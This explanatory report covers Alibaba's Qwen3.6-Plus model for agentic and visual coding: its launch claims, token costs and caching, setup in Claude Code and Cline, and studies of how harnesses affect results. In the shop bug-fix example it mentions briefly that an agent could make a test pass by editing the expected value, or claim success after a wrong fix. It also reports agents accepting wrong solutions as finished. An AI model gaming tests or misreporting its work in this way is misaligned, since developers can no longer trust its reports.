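# Agentic coding and visual coding in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus

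## What Qwen3.6-Plus is and what Alibaba said it can do

Qwen3.6-Plus is a large language model that the Chinese technology group Alibaba released on 2 April 2026. It succeeded Qwen3.5-Plus, which came out in February. The model accepts text, images and video but produces only text, including code.

Alibaba emphasized agentic coding and visual coding at the launch. In agentic coding, a model carries out many steps of a programming job by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands, whereas an ordinary chatbot would return code for someone to paste in. In visual coding, a model produces working code from a picture of an interface, such as a screenshot or mockup. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026), published the same evening, describes the launch as an attempt to regain momentum in a fast-moving race.

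The model is closed, so outsiders cannot download its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, or run it on their own hardware. Anyone who wants to test it has to send tasks to a copy on Alibaba's servers. Developers can connect their programs to it through Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, called Bailian in China, and anyone can try it in Qwen Chat, a chat service.

Alibaba had built much of Qwen's following on models that people could download, and at the launch it promised to release smaller Qwen3.6 models openly. It has since made the weights of the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B free to download, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Alibaba seems to have kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed to make money. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) lists it among several closed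 models with which the company was trying to earn more from AI.

### Six terms

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. Qwen Cloud's *Token counting*, part of Alibaba's developer documentation, gives a rule of thumb of four English characters or one and a half Chinese characters per token. Alibaba bills by the token.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. In a coding task, it has to hold the instructions, the files the model has opened and the output of the commands it has run.

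A model that returns only text cannot open a file itself, but it can make a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool, such as a file reader, and provides its input. A program outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. Alibaba Cloud calls this "function calling" in its developer documentation and describes it as a way for models to reach outside services, databases or a developer's own functions.

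A coding agent is a model that makes such calls in a loop to write, test and debug code. The program that runs the loop is called the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) defines it as the layer that manages, among other things, an agent's context, tools, state, permissions and recovery from errors. Claude Code, from the American AI company Anthropic, is a harness, and so is Cline. Both can work with models from more than one company.

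A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real problem reports from public software projects, and a model's fix counts only if the project's tests pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model working together. The same model can therefore score differently in different harnesses, which complicates most comparisons between companies.

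### The press release and the technical post

Alibaba set out its claims in two main texts. Alibaba Cloud (2026), the group's cloud computing arm, issued a press release from Hangzhou on 2 April. The Qwen team, which develops the models, wrote a technical post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*, subtitled "Towards Real World Agents". The two texts overlap a good deal, but where they differ, the claims in the release are usually larger.

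The release's central claim is about repository-level engineering, which means finding and changing code across the files that make up a software project (its repository). Alibaba wrote that on these tasks, and on frontend development (building the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser), the model "autonomously plans, tests, and iterates on code to deliver production-ready solutions". It said the model manages the whole process "from objective breakdown to final refinement". Read literally, that means a person states a goal, and the model splits it into steps, writes the code, tests it and revises it until it is fit to use. Alibaba did not define "production-ready", so nobody can check the claim as it stands. Benchmarks measure something narrower, usually whether the code passes a set of tests.

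The Qwen team focused more on how the model ranks against others. Near the top of its post, it wrote that the model "sets a new state-of-the-art standard" in work ranging from frontend development to repository-level problems. A few paragraphs later, it made the milder claim that the model "closely matches industry leaders" on the main code repair benchmarks. CnTechPost quotes Alibaba as calling it "China's most capable model for programming". The second and third claims are compatible, but a model that closely matches the leaders in code repair has not set a new standard there. The team also listed harder and longer repository-level tasks among its aims for future models. The release has no similar qualification.

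Alibaba applies its own phrase "capability loop" more broadly in some documents than in others. In the release, Alibaba applied it to the whole model, saying that Qwen3.6-Plus "is optimized for" the loop, meaning the ability to perceive, reason and act within a single workflow. An article from Alizila, Alibaba's news site, which Alibaba Cloud reposted, similarly describes the loop as being at the core of the model. The Qwen team used the phrase only under the heading "Visual Agents", for work that starts from images, video or the contents of a screen. The team described a loop with four stages (perception, understanding, reasoning and task execution) and called it a goal it was moving towards step by step.

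The narrower use is easier to define. A model clearly goes through all the stages when it looks at a screenshot, writes a web page and then corrects the page using tools. When every input to a repair job is text, "perceive" adds little to the ordinary description of a coding agent.

The documents also differ on visual coding. According to the release, the model can interpret screenshots of user interfaces, hand-drawn wireframes or product prototypes and "instantly generate functional frontend code". A wireframe is a bare sketch of a page's layout, with boxes for pictures and buttons. The Qwen team lists screenshots, prototypes, design mockups and instructions that mix text with images, but not hand-drawn wireframes. A sketch on paper lacks most of the detail in a screenshot, including colours, fonts and exact spacing, so good results on screenshots would not show that the model can generate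 working code from sketches.

The two texts also differ on how quickly the model works and how finished its first draft is. The release uses the word "instantly", while the team wrote of "gradually closing the loop" between reading an interface, generating the code and using tools to modify it. That describes a process of several rounds, in which the first draft may contain mistakes.

The documents give the same default context window for Qwen3.6-Plus, one million tokens, which is roughly four million characters of English by Qwen Cloud's rule of thumb. In the release, Alibaba linked this size directly to repository-level engineering. *qwen3.6-plus*, Alibaba Cloud's reference page for the model, lists the precise limits. One call can contain at most 991,808 tokens of input, or 983,616 when the model reasons in writing before it answers, and the answer can be up to 65,536 tokens long.

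"By default" means that developers don't have to request the long window, but using it costs extra. In Alibaba's Beijing region, a million tokens cost 2 yuan (about $0.29) as input and 12 yuan as output for calls with up to 256,000 tokens of input. Above that length, both prices quadruple, to 8 and 48 yuan. A single call that fills the window can cost about 8 yuan in input alone, and an agent may make dozens of calls on one job. However, Alibaba steeply discounts text already stored from an earlier call.

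Finally, Alibaba said the model works with coding tools from other companies and developers. The release lists OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cline, and the technical post adds Kilo Code, OpenCode and Alibaba's own Qwen Code. Model Studio accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their models, so a tool that can send such requests can send them to Alibaba instead. This compatibility does not imply that the model performs equally well in each tool.

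In the post, Alibaba also introduced preserve_thinking, a setting for long jobs that keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation. Alibaba recommends the setting for agents but leaves it off by default.

### What Alibaba left out

Alibaba did not disclose the model's number of weights, its architecture, or how the team trained it in either document. CnTechPost relays one general statement from the company about the training data, that the model learned from "native multimodal data", which suggests it trained on text and images together from the start.

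Alibaba disclosed more about the architecture of the previous model. Alibaba Cloud's reference page *qwen3.5-plus* describes a hybrid of linear attention, which uses less computation to relate the tokens in a long text to each other, and a sparse mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network work on any given token. The page for Qwen3.6-Plus has no such description. The Qwen team later wrote on its official GitHub account that Qwen3.8 also builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5. Qwen3.6-Plus came between the two and probably shares that architecture, but this is an inference.

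The lack of information about training matters more for judging the model, because outsiders cannot tell how far the team prepared it for particular harnesses or for tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Alibaba did outline how it trained the later Qwen3.7-Max. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, the company used many combinations of task, harness and verifier (the component that decides whether an attempt succeeded) so that the model would not learn tricks that work in only one set-up. It is unknown whether Qwen3.6-Plus had any training of this kind.

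### Later models, and whether Alibaba still offers this one

Alibaba soon followed Qwen3.6-Plus with Qwen3.7-Max and a preview of Qwen3.7-Plus, and then with Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). With Qwen3.8, the company openly released a model of its top "Max" class for the first time. It then went back to closed weights for Qwen4-Max, Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Qwen4-Max became generally available on 16 November after a five-day preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

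In late April, Alibaba Cloud's *Models* recommended Qwen3.6-Plus for large codebases in tools such as Claude Code. By August, the company's documentation directed users looking for a coding model to Qwen3.7-Plus or Qwen3.8-Max.

On 3 December 2026, Alibaba still listed the older model for sale in Beijing, Singapore, Frankfurt, Virginia, Tokyo and Hong Kong, with current rate limits. The company describes the version customers get under the name "qwen3.6-plus" as functionally equivalent to the 2 April snapshot, so test results from the spring should still apply.

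Under its *Model decommissioning policy*, Alibaba Cloud gives at least three months' notice before shutting down a stable model, and closes the model to new users as soon as it gives notice. The next shutdown date is 19 January 2027, but the policy does not list the models affected, so it is unclear whether Qwen3.6-Plus is one of them.

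## How the model works through a repository task, and what a 1-million-token context adds

Qwen3.6-Plus keeps no memory of a job between calls, so the harness sends its standing instructions, the list of available tools and the history of the job so far with every call. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop used by SuperCoder, a coding agent from their employer, SuperAGI. The harness adds the result of each tool call to the history and calls the model again, until the model replies with text and no tool call. Most other harnesses work in roughly the same way.

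### A bug fix across three files

Suppose an online shop's code fills several hundred Python files. A customer with a 10% discount code buys $100 worth of goods. The shop correctly charges the card $90, but the receipt shows $100. A developer pastes the customer's complaint into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

The fault involves three files, but the model starts with no information about which files are involved or what they do. The code in orders.py adds up the prices to get the order's total, without subtracting discounts. The code in checkout.py subtracts the discount and charges the card but doesn't save the discount with the order. The code in receipt.py prints the total from orders.py.

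The model begins by reading the issue, which the harness has placed in the first request. The issue mentions a wrong total only on the receipt. If the model takes this literally, it will try to change the total printed there, even though the same error may appear in the customer's order history and the shop's accounts.

Next, the model issues a search for every line that contains "receipt" or "discount", and the harness runs it and returns the matches. The model then opens receipt.py, which gets the total from orders.py, and goes on to open orders.py and checkout.py. It could still choose the wrong file to change. The complaint matches receipt.py most closely, but a patch there could make the receipt correct while leaving the stored total wrong.

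Agents often fail to find the right files. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, logged OpenAI-based agents on 287 tasks, such as finding the source of a reproduced failure or the tests related to a change. In 27% to 35% of the tasks, the agents never touched any of the files they needed. When they did reach one, it was typically by the second or third step. Qin and Xie did not check whether the agents could then write a working fix, or test Qwen3.6-Plus.

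In its reasoning, the model now plans to save the discount with the order, subtract it in orders.py and add a discount line to the receipt. The harness does little at this stage, although some harnesses provide a to-do list as a tool. This plan is flawed because checkout.py already subtracts the discount.

To edit the files, the model sends the harness the text to replace and the new text. The harness makes the change on disk, or returns an error if the old text doesn't match the file. An edit can be applied without an error and still be wrong, as happens here.

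The model then sends the harness a command to run the project's tests. The harness returns the output, which shows that one test failed because the charge was $81 instead of the expected $90. This step depends on the quality of the tests. If nobody had written a test for a discounted purchase, every test would pass and the shop would start undercharging everyone who used a code, which would be worse than the original bug.

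The model can infer from the failure that the code now applies the discount twice, since $81 is $90 less another 10%. It removes the subtraction from checkout.py and requests another test run, which passes. It could also have made the test pass by changing the expected value to $81, and a harness that only runs commands would show a pass either way.

Finally, the model writes a short summary without a tool call, and the harness stops. The basic loop doesn't check that the job is finished, so a model that edits receipt.py and announces success ends the session even if the edit is wrong. A harness can also stop a job before it is finished. In *The Physical Cost of Context*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness, at most 32 calls for each of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. In the standard set-up, it ran out of calls on 55 problems and solved 30.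 They used a model on their own hardware, so the figures are not direct evidence about Qwen3.6-Plus, but they show how much a call limit can matter.

Qwen3.6-Plus relies on a harness to do the autonomous work that Alibaba credits to it. The model chooses each step, and the harness carries out the searches, edits and tests.

### What happens to the model's reasoning

Alibaba's service keeps only the reasoning the model has written since the latest user message, unless a developer turns on preserve_thinking.

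In the shop example, the default does no harm while the model is working on the developer's first message. When the test fails, the model can still see why it moved the discount into orders.py. If the developer then writes, "Refunds are wrong too," the model can see the files it read and the edits it made, but it can no longer see its reasons for them. It may have to work them out again, or it may reach a different conclusion and undo part of its own fix. A harness that passed tool results back as ordinary user messages would make the model lose its reasons at every step.

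Alibaba Cloud says that keeping the full reasoning "can enhance decision consistency" and in many cases reduces the total number of tokens, because the model repeats less of its reasoning. Both claims are plausible, but Alibaba gave no figures for either when it introduced the setting. Alibaba also didn't specify in its notes on the launch benchmarks whether the setting was on, so the scores can't be used to test these claims.

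### What a session costs

Because the harness resends the history with every call, a long job reads far more tokens than it ever holds at once. Suppose the first call contains 20,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000, for file contents, test output and the model's own replies. Over 40 calls, the input adds up to:

40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 800,000 + 1,560,000 = 2,360,000 tokens

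The last call is the largest, at 20,000 + 39 × 2,000 = 98,000 tokens, which is less than a tenth of the model's context window. Across all its calls, the session reads more than twice the window's size. The bill depends on this total, which can exceed the window because the window limits only individual calls.

At Alibaba's Beijing price of 2 yuan per million tokens, the input costs 4.72 yuan (about $0.68). Caching reduces this a lot. The server stores the beginning of a request after processing it, and reuses that work when the next request starts with the same text. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache*, storing text typically costs 125% of the normal input price and reusing it costs 10%. For Qwen3.6-Plus in Beijing, that is 2.5 and 0.2 yuan per million tokens. If every call reuses all of the previous one, the session stores 98,000 tokens once and reads the other 2,262,000 from the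 cache:

0.098 × 2.5 + 2.262 × 0.2 = 0.245 + 0.452 ≈ 0.70 yuan

That is about $0.10, or 85% less. The model's output costs extra, and Alibaba counts written reasoning as output. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per call, the output comes to 0.48 yuan, so with caching it makes up about 40% of the bill. Alibaba Cloud charges nearly twice as much in Singapore:

| Cost of the 40-call session, in yuan | Beijing | Singapore |
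|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | 4.72 | 8.84 |
| Input with caching | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| Output (40,000 tokens) | 0.48 | 0.90 |

WaveSpeedAI's reseller page, *qwen/qwen3.6-plus*, lists prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, the same as the Singapore prices. At these prices, the whole session costs about $0.30 with caching and $1.30 without.

A developer can easily miss the caching discount. Alibaba caches text automatically for some models but not for Qwen3.6-Plus, so the harness has to mark the text to store. Alibaba Cloud's *Explicit Cache Best Practices* lists Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw among the tools that add these markers automatically when they connect through Alibaba's Anthropic-compatible address. Caching isn't available for the dated 2 April snapshot, which a developer might request to keep results reproducible.

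Stored text also expires after five minutes without use, so if the shop's tests took six minutes to run, the next call would have to store the whole history again. With 60,000 tokens of history, that call's input would cost 0.15 yuan, compared with less than 0.02 yuan if the cache had not expired.

Harnesses sometimes delete old tool output to save tokens, but this can raise the cost for the same reason. Yu and colleagues tested a policy that kept only the five most recent outputs and replaced older ones with short placeholders. It cut the input per task from 225,600 tokens to 150,500. But each deletion changed text that the server had already stored, so the number of tokens it had to process from scratch rose from 10,000 to 70,800. At Alibaba's Beijing prices, the input for a task would cost about 0.07 yuan without the deletions and 0.19 yuan with them. The agent also solved 26 problems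 instead of 29, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

The prices also allow a rough check of Alibaba's claim that preserve_thinking saves tokens. Suppose the model has written 30,000 tokens of reasoning before the developer's second message, and then makes another 20 calls. Keeping the reasoning adds 600,000 input tokens, which cost 0.12 yuan from the cache. Output costs 12 yuan per million tokens, so the setting pays for itself if it saves 10,000 tokens of new reasoning. Without caching, the setting would have to save 100,000, which seems unlikely. Discarding the reasoning also adds cost, because it changes the history and probably forces the server to store part of it again.

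### The surcharge for long inputs

The example session never reaches Alibaba's higher prices, which start above 256,000 input tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* states that a single request's total input determines the price of every token in that request, so the cost jumps at the threshold. In Beijing, without caching, a call with 256,000 input tokens costs 0.51 yuan, and one with 258,000 costs 2.06 yuan. If the session kept growing at the same rate, it would cross the threshold on its 120th call. In Singapore, the input price also quadruples at the threshold, while the output price only doubles.

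Above the threshold, Qwen3.6-Plus is now poor value compared with Alibaba's newer models. Its list prices in Beijing are 8 yuan per million input tokens and 48 yuan per million output tokens, while Qwen3.7-Plus costs 6 and 24 yuan at the same length. Even Qwen4-Max, the current flagship, costs less for output, at 30 yuan, and only a little more for input, at 10 yuan.

### How much code fits in the window

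If a line of code averages 40 characters, including indentation, it takes about 10 tokens by Qwen Cloud's rule of thumb, so a million tokens hold about 100,000 lines. Code varies, so a more realistic range is 80,000 to 125,000 lines. The session's history takes up some of that space.

A million tokens is enough for many small projects but probably not for a typical large one. Qin and Xie collected 308 snapshots of 25 public repositories, with 392,000 files, or about 1,270 per snapshot. To fit into a million tokens, those files would have to average fewer than 80 lines each. They also split the files into 7.9 million search chunks, about 20 per file, so the average snapshot would fit only if the chunks were no longer than about four lines or overlapped heavily. However, a few very large repositories may raise that average.

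### Loading the repository or searching it

Suppose the shop's code came to 600,000 tokens, or about 60,000 lines, and the harness loaded all of it at the start. The context in the same 40-call session would then grow from 620,000 to 698,000 tokens. The session's input would total 26.4 million tokens and cost 211 yuan (about $31) without caching, or 27.5 yuan (about $4) with it. By comparison, the session that searches for its files costs 0.70 yuan.

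With everything loaded, the model could skip most of its searches and might need fewer calls, but it would still cost more. Storing the code on the first call alone costs 6.2 yuan, almost nine times the input bill for the whole searching session. Rate limits could also slow a team of developers, because Alibaba allows an account 5 million tokens per minute, enough for about five calls that fill the window.

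A compromise that uses fewer tokens is to load only the code that looks relevant. Yu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the smaller open models in the same family. The agent had to find the code that an issue referred to, but not fix the issue. It started with either the issue alone or the issue plus ten pieces of code chosen by a search system. With the added code, the agent needed 8.4 calls on average instead of 13.0 and read a third fewer tokens. On a separate set of 450 issues, its accuracy was almost the same, at 47.8% against 47.0%.

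The advantage disappeared when the agent had to fix the bugs as well. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the head start reduced the average number of calls only from 26.1 to 25.7, and the agent solved 29 problems instead of 30. The reason is uncertain because the two experiments used different harnesses and server set-ups, but it may be that searching is only a small part of a full repair and most of the calls are for editing and testing.

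Bhola and colleagues found a larger benefit from giving the agent a better way to search. They built an index of each repository that recorded what each piece of code does and which functions call which others. They ran SuperCoder with and without the index on 91 real problems, three times each, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. The agent solved 50.4% of the problems with the index and 41.9% without it.

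With the index, at least one of the first five files the agent turned to was a file it had to change in 84.5% of runs, up from 44.3%, but the share of problems solved rose by only 8.5 percentage points. Presumably, the agent without the index often found the right file later, or the agent with the index found the file and still wrote a bad patch.

OpenCode, which uses plain text search instead of an index, solved 45.3% of the same problems with the same model. The difference between OpenCode and SuperCoder with its index was not statistically significant. SuperAGI has an interest in showing that its own product's index works, although it released its results database.

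Neither group tested an agent with a whole repository in its context, so the argument against loading everything is based on price. Loading a whole repository might make sense for a small project, or for a question that depends on most of the code, such as whether any file still uses an outdated function, though a text search would often be enough to answer that.

### Longer sessions

The large window is probably more useful for keeping a long history than for loading a repository. At 2,000 tokens per call, the example session would reach 200,000 tokens on its 91st call. A harness using a model with a 200,000-token window would then have to delete or summarize part of the history. With Qwen3.6-Plus, the session could continue until about the 480th call before reaching the input limit, though the surcharge would apply from the 120th.

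A summary can lose information that the agent needs later. In the code-finding test, Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the early history with a short summary once the agent had opened its first file. Accuracy did not fall, but the agent made 13% more calls than with the full history, perhaps because it had to search again for code that the summary left out. A harness with spare context can put off such summaries, though Alibaba's prices may still make it sensible to write one just before 256,000 tokens.

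### Accuracy at long context

All of this assumes that the model can still use what is in a very long context. Language models often become less accurate when the relevant lines sit among a lot of irrelevant text, and a million-token window guarantees only that the service will accept the input.

Alibaba's published coding scores don't show what the full 1-million-token context adds. Where its notes state a context length for a coding test, it is 200,000 tokens for the SWE-bench family and 256,000 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. These tests therefore used at most about a quarter of the window. In WideSearch, which tests information gathering, Alibaba also capped the context at 256,000 tokens, and its harness removed old tool output once the total passed 208,896. Alibaba may have limited the context to save money or to treat all the models alike, so the limits aren't evidence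 that the model does badly with more.

In its launch post, Alibaba also claimed new records in "precise information extraction from ultra-long contexts", but its test notes give no context length above 256,000 tokens. About a month after the model's release, the price-comparison site CloudPrice listed it with a score of 0.7 on a test called "LCR", which put it 19th on the site. This is probably the long-context reasoning benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. CloudPrice doesn't state how long the inputs were, and a single score cannot show how accuracy changes with length.

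To find out, someone could give Qwen3.6-Plus the same bugs surrounded by 100,000, then 300,000, then 900,000 tokens of other code, and count how many it fixes each time. Nobody seems to have published such a test for this model.

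## Using the model in Claude Code, Cline and other tools

Claude Code can run on Alibaba's model because a harness and a model exchange only structured text, and Model Studio accepts and returns that text in Anthropic's format. Cline and many other tools use Model Studio's OpenAI-style interfaces instead. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Anthropic-compatible Messages*, a developer can move a program from Anthropic to Model Studio by changing the server address, access key and model name.

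### One request, there and back

Suppose the developer with the faulty receipts is using Claude Code. Each request contains the instructions, the history, the model's name and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and input format. Claude Code sends the request and the developer's API key to Alibaba's server, which checks the key and runs the model.

To read receipt.py, the model replies with a "tool_use" block containing the name of the file-reading tool, the file's path and an identifier for the call. The reply's stop reason is also "tool_use", and Claude Code then runs the tool.

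If its permission rules allow, Claude Code reads the file on the developer's computer. It puts the text in a "tool_result" block with the call's identifier, so that the model can match results to calls when there are several. Then it sends the longer history back to Alibaba. The loop ends when the model returns "end_turn" as its stop reason.

Claude Code doesn't have to run every tool itself. Alibaba can run web searches on its own servers, and it supports this for Qwen3.6-Plus.

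### Setting up Claude Code

At launch, Alibaba Cloud gave four settings for using Qwen3.6-Plus in Claude Code. The base address sends requests to Alibaba instead of Anthropic, and the access token identifies the account to bill. The other two settings specify the main model, which handles most tasks, and the "small fast model", which handles minor background jobs. Alibaba set both to Qwen3.6-Plus.

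By May, the instructions had more model settings. Qwen Cloud's *Claude Code* lists separate settings for the models that replace Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and for subagents, which are helpers that work on part of a job. For customers who pay by the token, Qwen Cloud put the smaller Qwen3.6-Flash in the Haiku setting and Qwen3.6-Plus in the rest. It warns that requests may fail if a developer leaves one of these settings empty, because Claude Code then requests an Anthropic model. Another setting skips Anthropic's login check.

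Following these steps does not give the developer the million-token window, because Claude Code assumes a window of 200,000 tokens by default, according to Alibaba Cloud's current guide, *Claude Code*. The developer can raise the limit with the CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONTEXT_TOKENS setting or by adding "[1m]" to the model's name. For Qwen3.6-Plus, a sensible maximum is 983,616 tokens, its input limit when it reasons before answering. Many developers may prefer to keep the default, which keeps each call below the 256,000-token threshold for higher prices.

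The current guide uses newer models in its examples, but Alibaba still lists Qwen3.6-Plus among the models that work through this interface.

### Cline, Qwen Code and OpenClaw

Alibaba's launch post mentions Cline, an extension for the code editor VS Code, but doesn't explain how to connect it. Alibaba Cloud's guide *Cline* gives the steps. Users click "Bring my own API key", choose "OpenAI Compatible" as the provider, and enter an address, a key and the model's name. Qwen Cloud's *VSCode AI coding extension* gives the same steps, with "qwen3.6-plus" as an example. If the model's reasoning mode causes an "invalid parameter" error, users can fix it with Cline's "R1 messages format" option.

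Cline also has a built-in "Alibaba Qwen" provider, where the user picks "International" or "China" and then a model from a menu. Alibaba Cloud has recommended the OpenAI-compatible route because it supports more models.

A common error in both Cline and Claude Code comes from using an API key that doesn't match the address. Alibaba sells access by the token, through a monthly Coding Plan, or through a Token Plan, and each option has its own keys and addresses.

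Qwen Code is Alibaba's open-source command-line harness. When Qwen3.6-Plus launched, anyone who signed in to Qwen Code got 1,000 free calls a day to the model. The offer ended on 15 April, less than two weeks later. Users now need a Coding Plan or an API key from Alibaba or another provider.

Alibaba also closed the Lite version of its Coding Plan to new subscribers on 20 March and stopped renewals on 13 April, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview*. The Pro version remains and includes Qwen3.6-Plus.

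OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, originally required users to edit a configuration file by hand. Alibaba Cloud's guide *OpenClaw* now describes a plugin that completes the setup after the user enters an API key.

### Gaps in the compatibility

Alibaba's interface supports the central parts of Anthropic's format, but not all of it. In May, Qwen Cloud's *Anthropic compatible* listed several unsupported features, including the headers that turn on Anthropic's experimental functions and the field that connects a request to outside tool servers. The interface also lacked a field that marks a tool result as an error, so the model has to recognize a failure from the result's text. That is easy when a test prints "FAILED" but harder when a command fails and prints nothing.

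The model may also lose its earlier reasoning, which it can use only if the harness sends it back. Qwen Cloud's May list marks reasoning blocks in the message history as unsupported, and the current reference describes them only for Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba's server ignores these blocks for Qwen3.6-Plus, the model loses its reasoning after every tool call in Claude Code, not just when the developer sends a new message. The reference doesn't list preserve_thinking either, so Claude Code users may be unable to turn it on.

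Some settings have the same name as Anthropic's but a different effect. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the limit on output tokens applies to the answer but not to the reasoning before it, so a developer who lowers the limit to save money may still pay for a lot of reasoning. A program can also request an answer in a fixed data structure, but Alibaba enforces the structure only for some models, not including Qwen3.6-Plus.

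Image support matters most for visual coding. In February, Alibaba Cloud's *Anthropic API compatibility* listed images as unsupported. They were supported by May, so a developer can now give the model a screenshot through Claude Code. It is unclear whether this worked on launch day.

A newer problem involves Claude Code's "auto" mode, in which a model decides whether each operation is safe to run without asking the developer. Recent versions use this mode by default in the terminal and VS Code. Alibaba warns Token Plan customers that the check sometimes returns no usable answer, in which case Claude Code doesn't run the operation. Alibaba suggests choosing a different model for the check or switching to a mode that asks for confirmation.

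### Where the code goes

Everything the agent reads goes to Alibaba, including source code, command output and any passwords in the files it opens. With a reseller such as OpenRouter, the data also passes through another company. A developer who can't accept this could run one of the smaller open Qwen3.6 models locally.

The address determines which region receives the requests. For the Anthropic-style interface, Alibaba lists addresses in Beijing, Singapore, Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo. The Claude Code instructions in the launch post use the Singapore address, while the pay-as-you-go example in the current guide uses the Beijing one. Developers who care where their code is sent should check the address before pasting it.

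Alibaba's set-up guides for Claude Code and Cline don't state how long the company keeps customers' code, whether its staff can read it or whether it uses the code for training. They also don't guarantee that processing and storage stay in the chosen region. If caching is on, Alibaba has to hold the text in some form for at least five minutes. A company with confidential code would need to settle the other questions in its contract with Alibaba.

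### How much the harness changes the results

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-Plus in Goose, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which are all open-source harnesses. Each harness had one attempt of up to 15 minutes at each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks that Alibaba released. The last column below is calculated from the paper's averages.

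| Harness | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | about 750 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | about 16,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | about 26,000 |

The model solved about the same number of tasks in each harness. But the test had only 50 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The 95% confidence interval for the model's solve rate in Goose compared with OpenCode runs from 12 percentage points lower to 8 points higher.

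Vats and Golev emphasize the fortyfold gap in tokens between Goose and OpenCode, but this is probably mostly an accounting error. The text that a harness resends with every call would hardly fit into 750 tokens, and Goose reports only a single total, which probably leaves out most of this repeated input. They acknowledge that accounting differences may contribute to the gap, but still treat it as a real difference in cost. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is more believable. OpenCode used 36% more tokens per solved task, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

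The harnesses also failed in different ways. With OpenHands-SDK, six of the failures were plausible but wrong solutions that the agent had accepted as finished. Vats and Golev found no such failures with Goose or OpenCode. A developer would have to check OpenHands-SDK's work more carefully, even though the pass rate is the same.

Other experiments found much larger effects, but with smaller Qwen3.6 models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 real software issues, three times each. One of the models was "Qwen 3.6-flash", for which the paper cites the release of the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It solved 38.5% of the issues in GenericAgent, 60.9% in OpenClaw and 62.8% in Hermes Agent. The range was narrower for the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 71.5% to 81.7%, so Qwen3.6-Plus may also be less sensitive to the choice of harness than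 the smaller Qwen model.

How a harness connects to a test can matter even more than the choice of harness. When Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw with the GLM 5.1 model, it solved 19.3% of the issues when it submitted its fixes as text and 71.2% when it edited the files directly. Most of the text fixes were too badly formatted for the scoring program to apply.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, studied what happens when the context window fills up. Lewis ran a compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two configurations of Yuj, a harness that Lewis helped build. The basic configuration sent the whole history with each call and stopped when the window was full. The managed one shortened old tool output and intervened when the agent kept repeating itself. Each had one attempt at the same 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, at three window sizes:

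| Context window, in tokens | Solved, basic | Solved, managed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The managed configuration helped a lot in the smallest context window and not at all in the largest, where fewer than 1% of attempts ran out of space. Qwen3.6-Plus has a large window, so it would probably gain little from this kind of management on similar problems. But Lewis didn't test any hosted models, and longer jobs could still fill the window.

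Part of any gap between two harnesses is luck, since an agent often gets different results when it repeats a task. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeating many of the runs unchanged. On 45 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of the problems in the median case, and so did rerunning the same harness.

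Liu and Han tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 445 other problems, and it solved 69.7% in Claude Code, 66.6% in OpenCode and 71.5% in mini-SWE-agent. When they repeated the mini-SWE-agent run, it solved 70.3%. The gaps between harnesses are far smaller than those in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, perhaps because Liu and Han compared only harnesses built for coding.

Anthropic presumably designs Claude Code's instructions and tools with its own models in mind, which could put Qwen3.6-Plus at a disadvantage there. Liu and Han's results are consistent with a small effect of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 1.8 points lower, though the Qwen model's difference could be due to chance.

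*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also points to a small disadvantage to using Claude Code, based on 36 AI research and development tasks with three attempts each. Moving Kimi-K2.7-Code, a Chinese coding model, from Claude Code to its own harness raised its average score by 0.055, and moving it to OpenCode raised it by 0.046. GPT-5.5 gained less than 0.02 from either move. The models' best scores out of three attempts barely changed, so they seem to have been less consistent in Claude Code rather than less capable.

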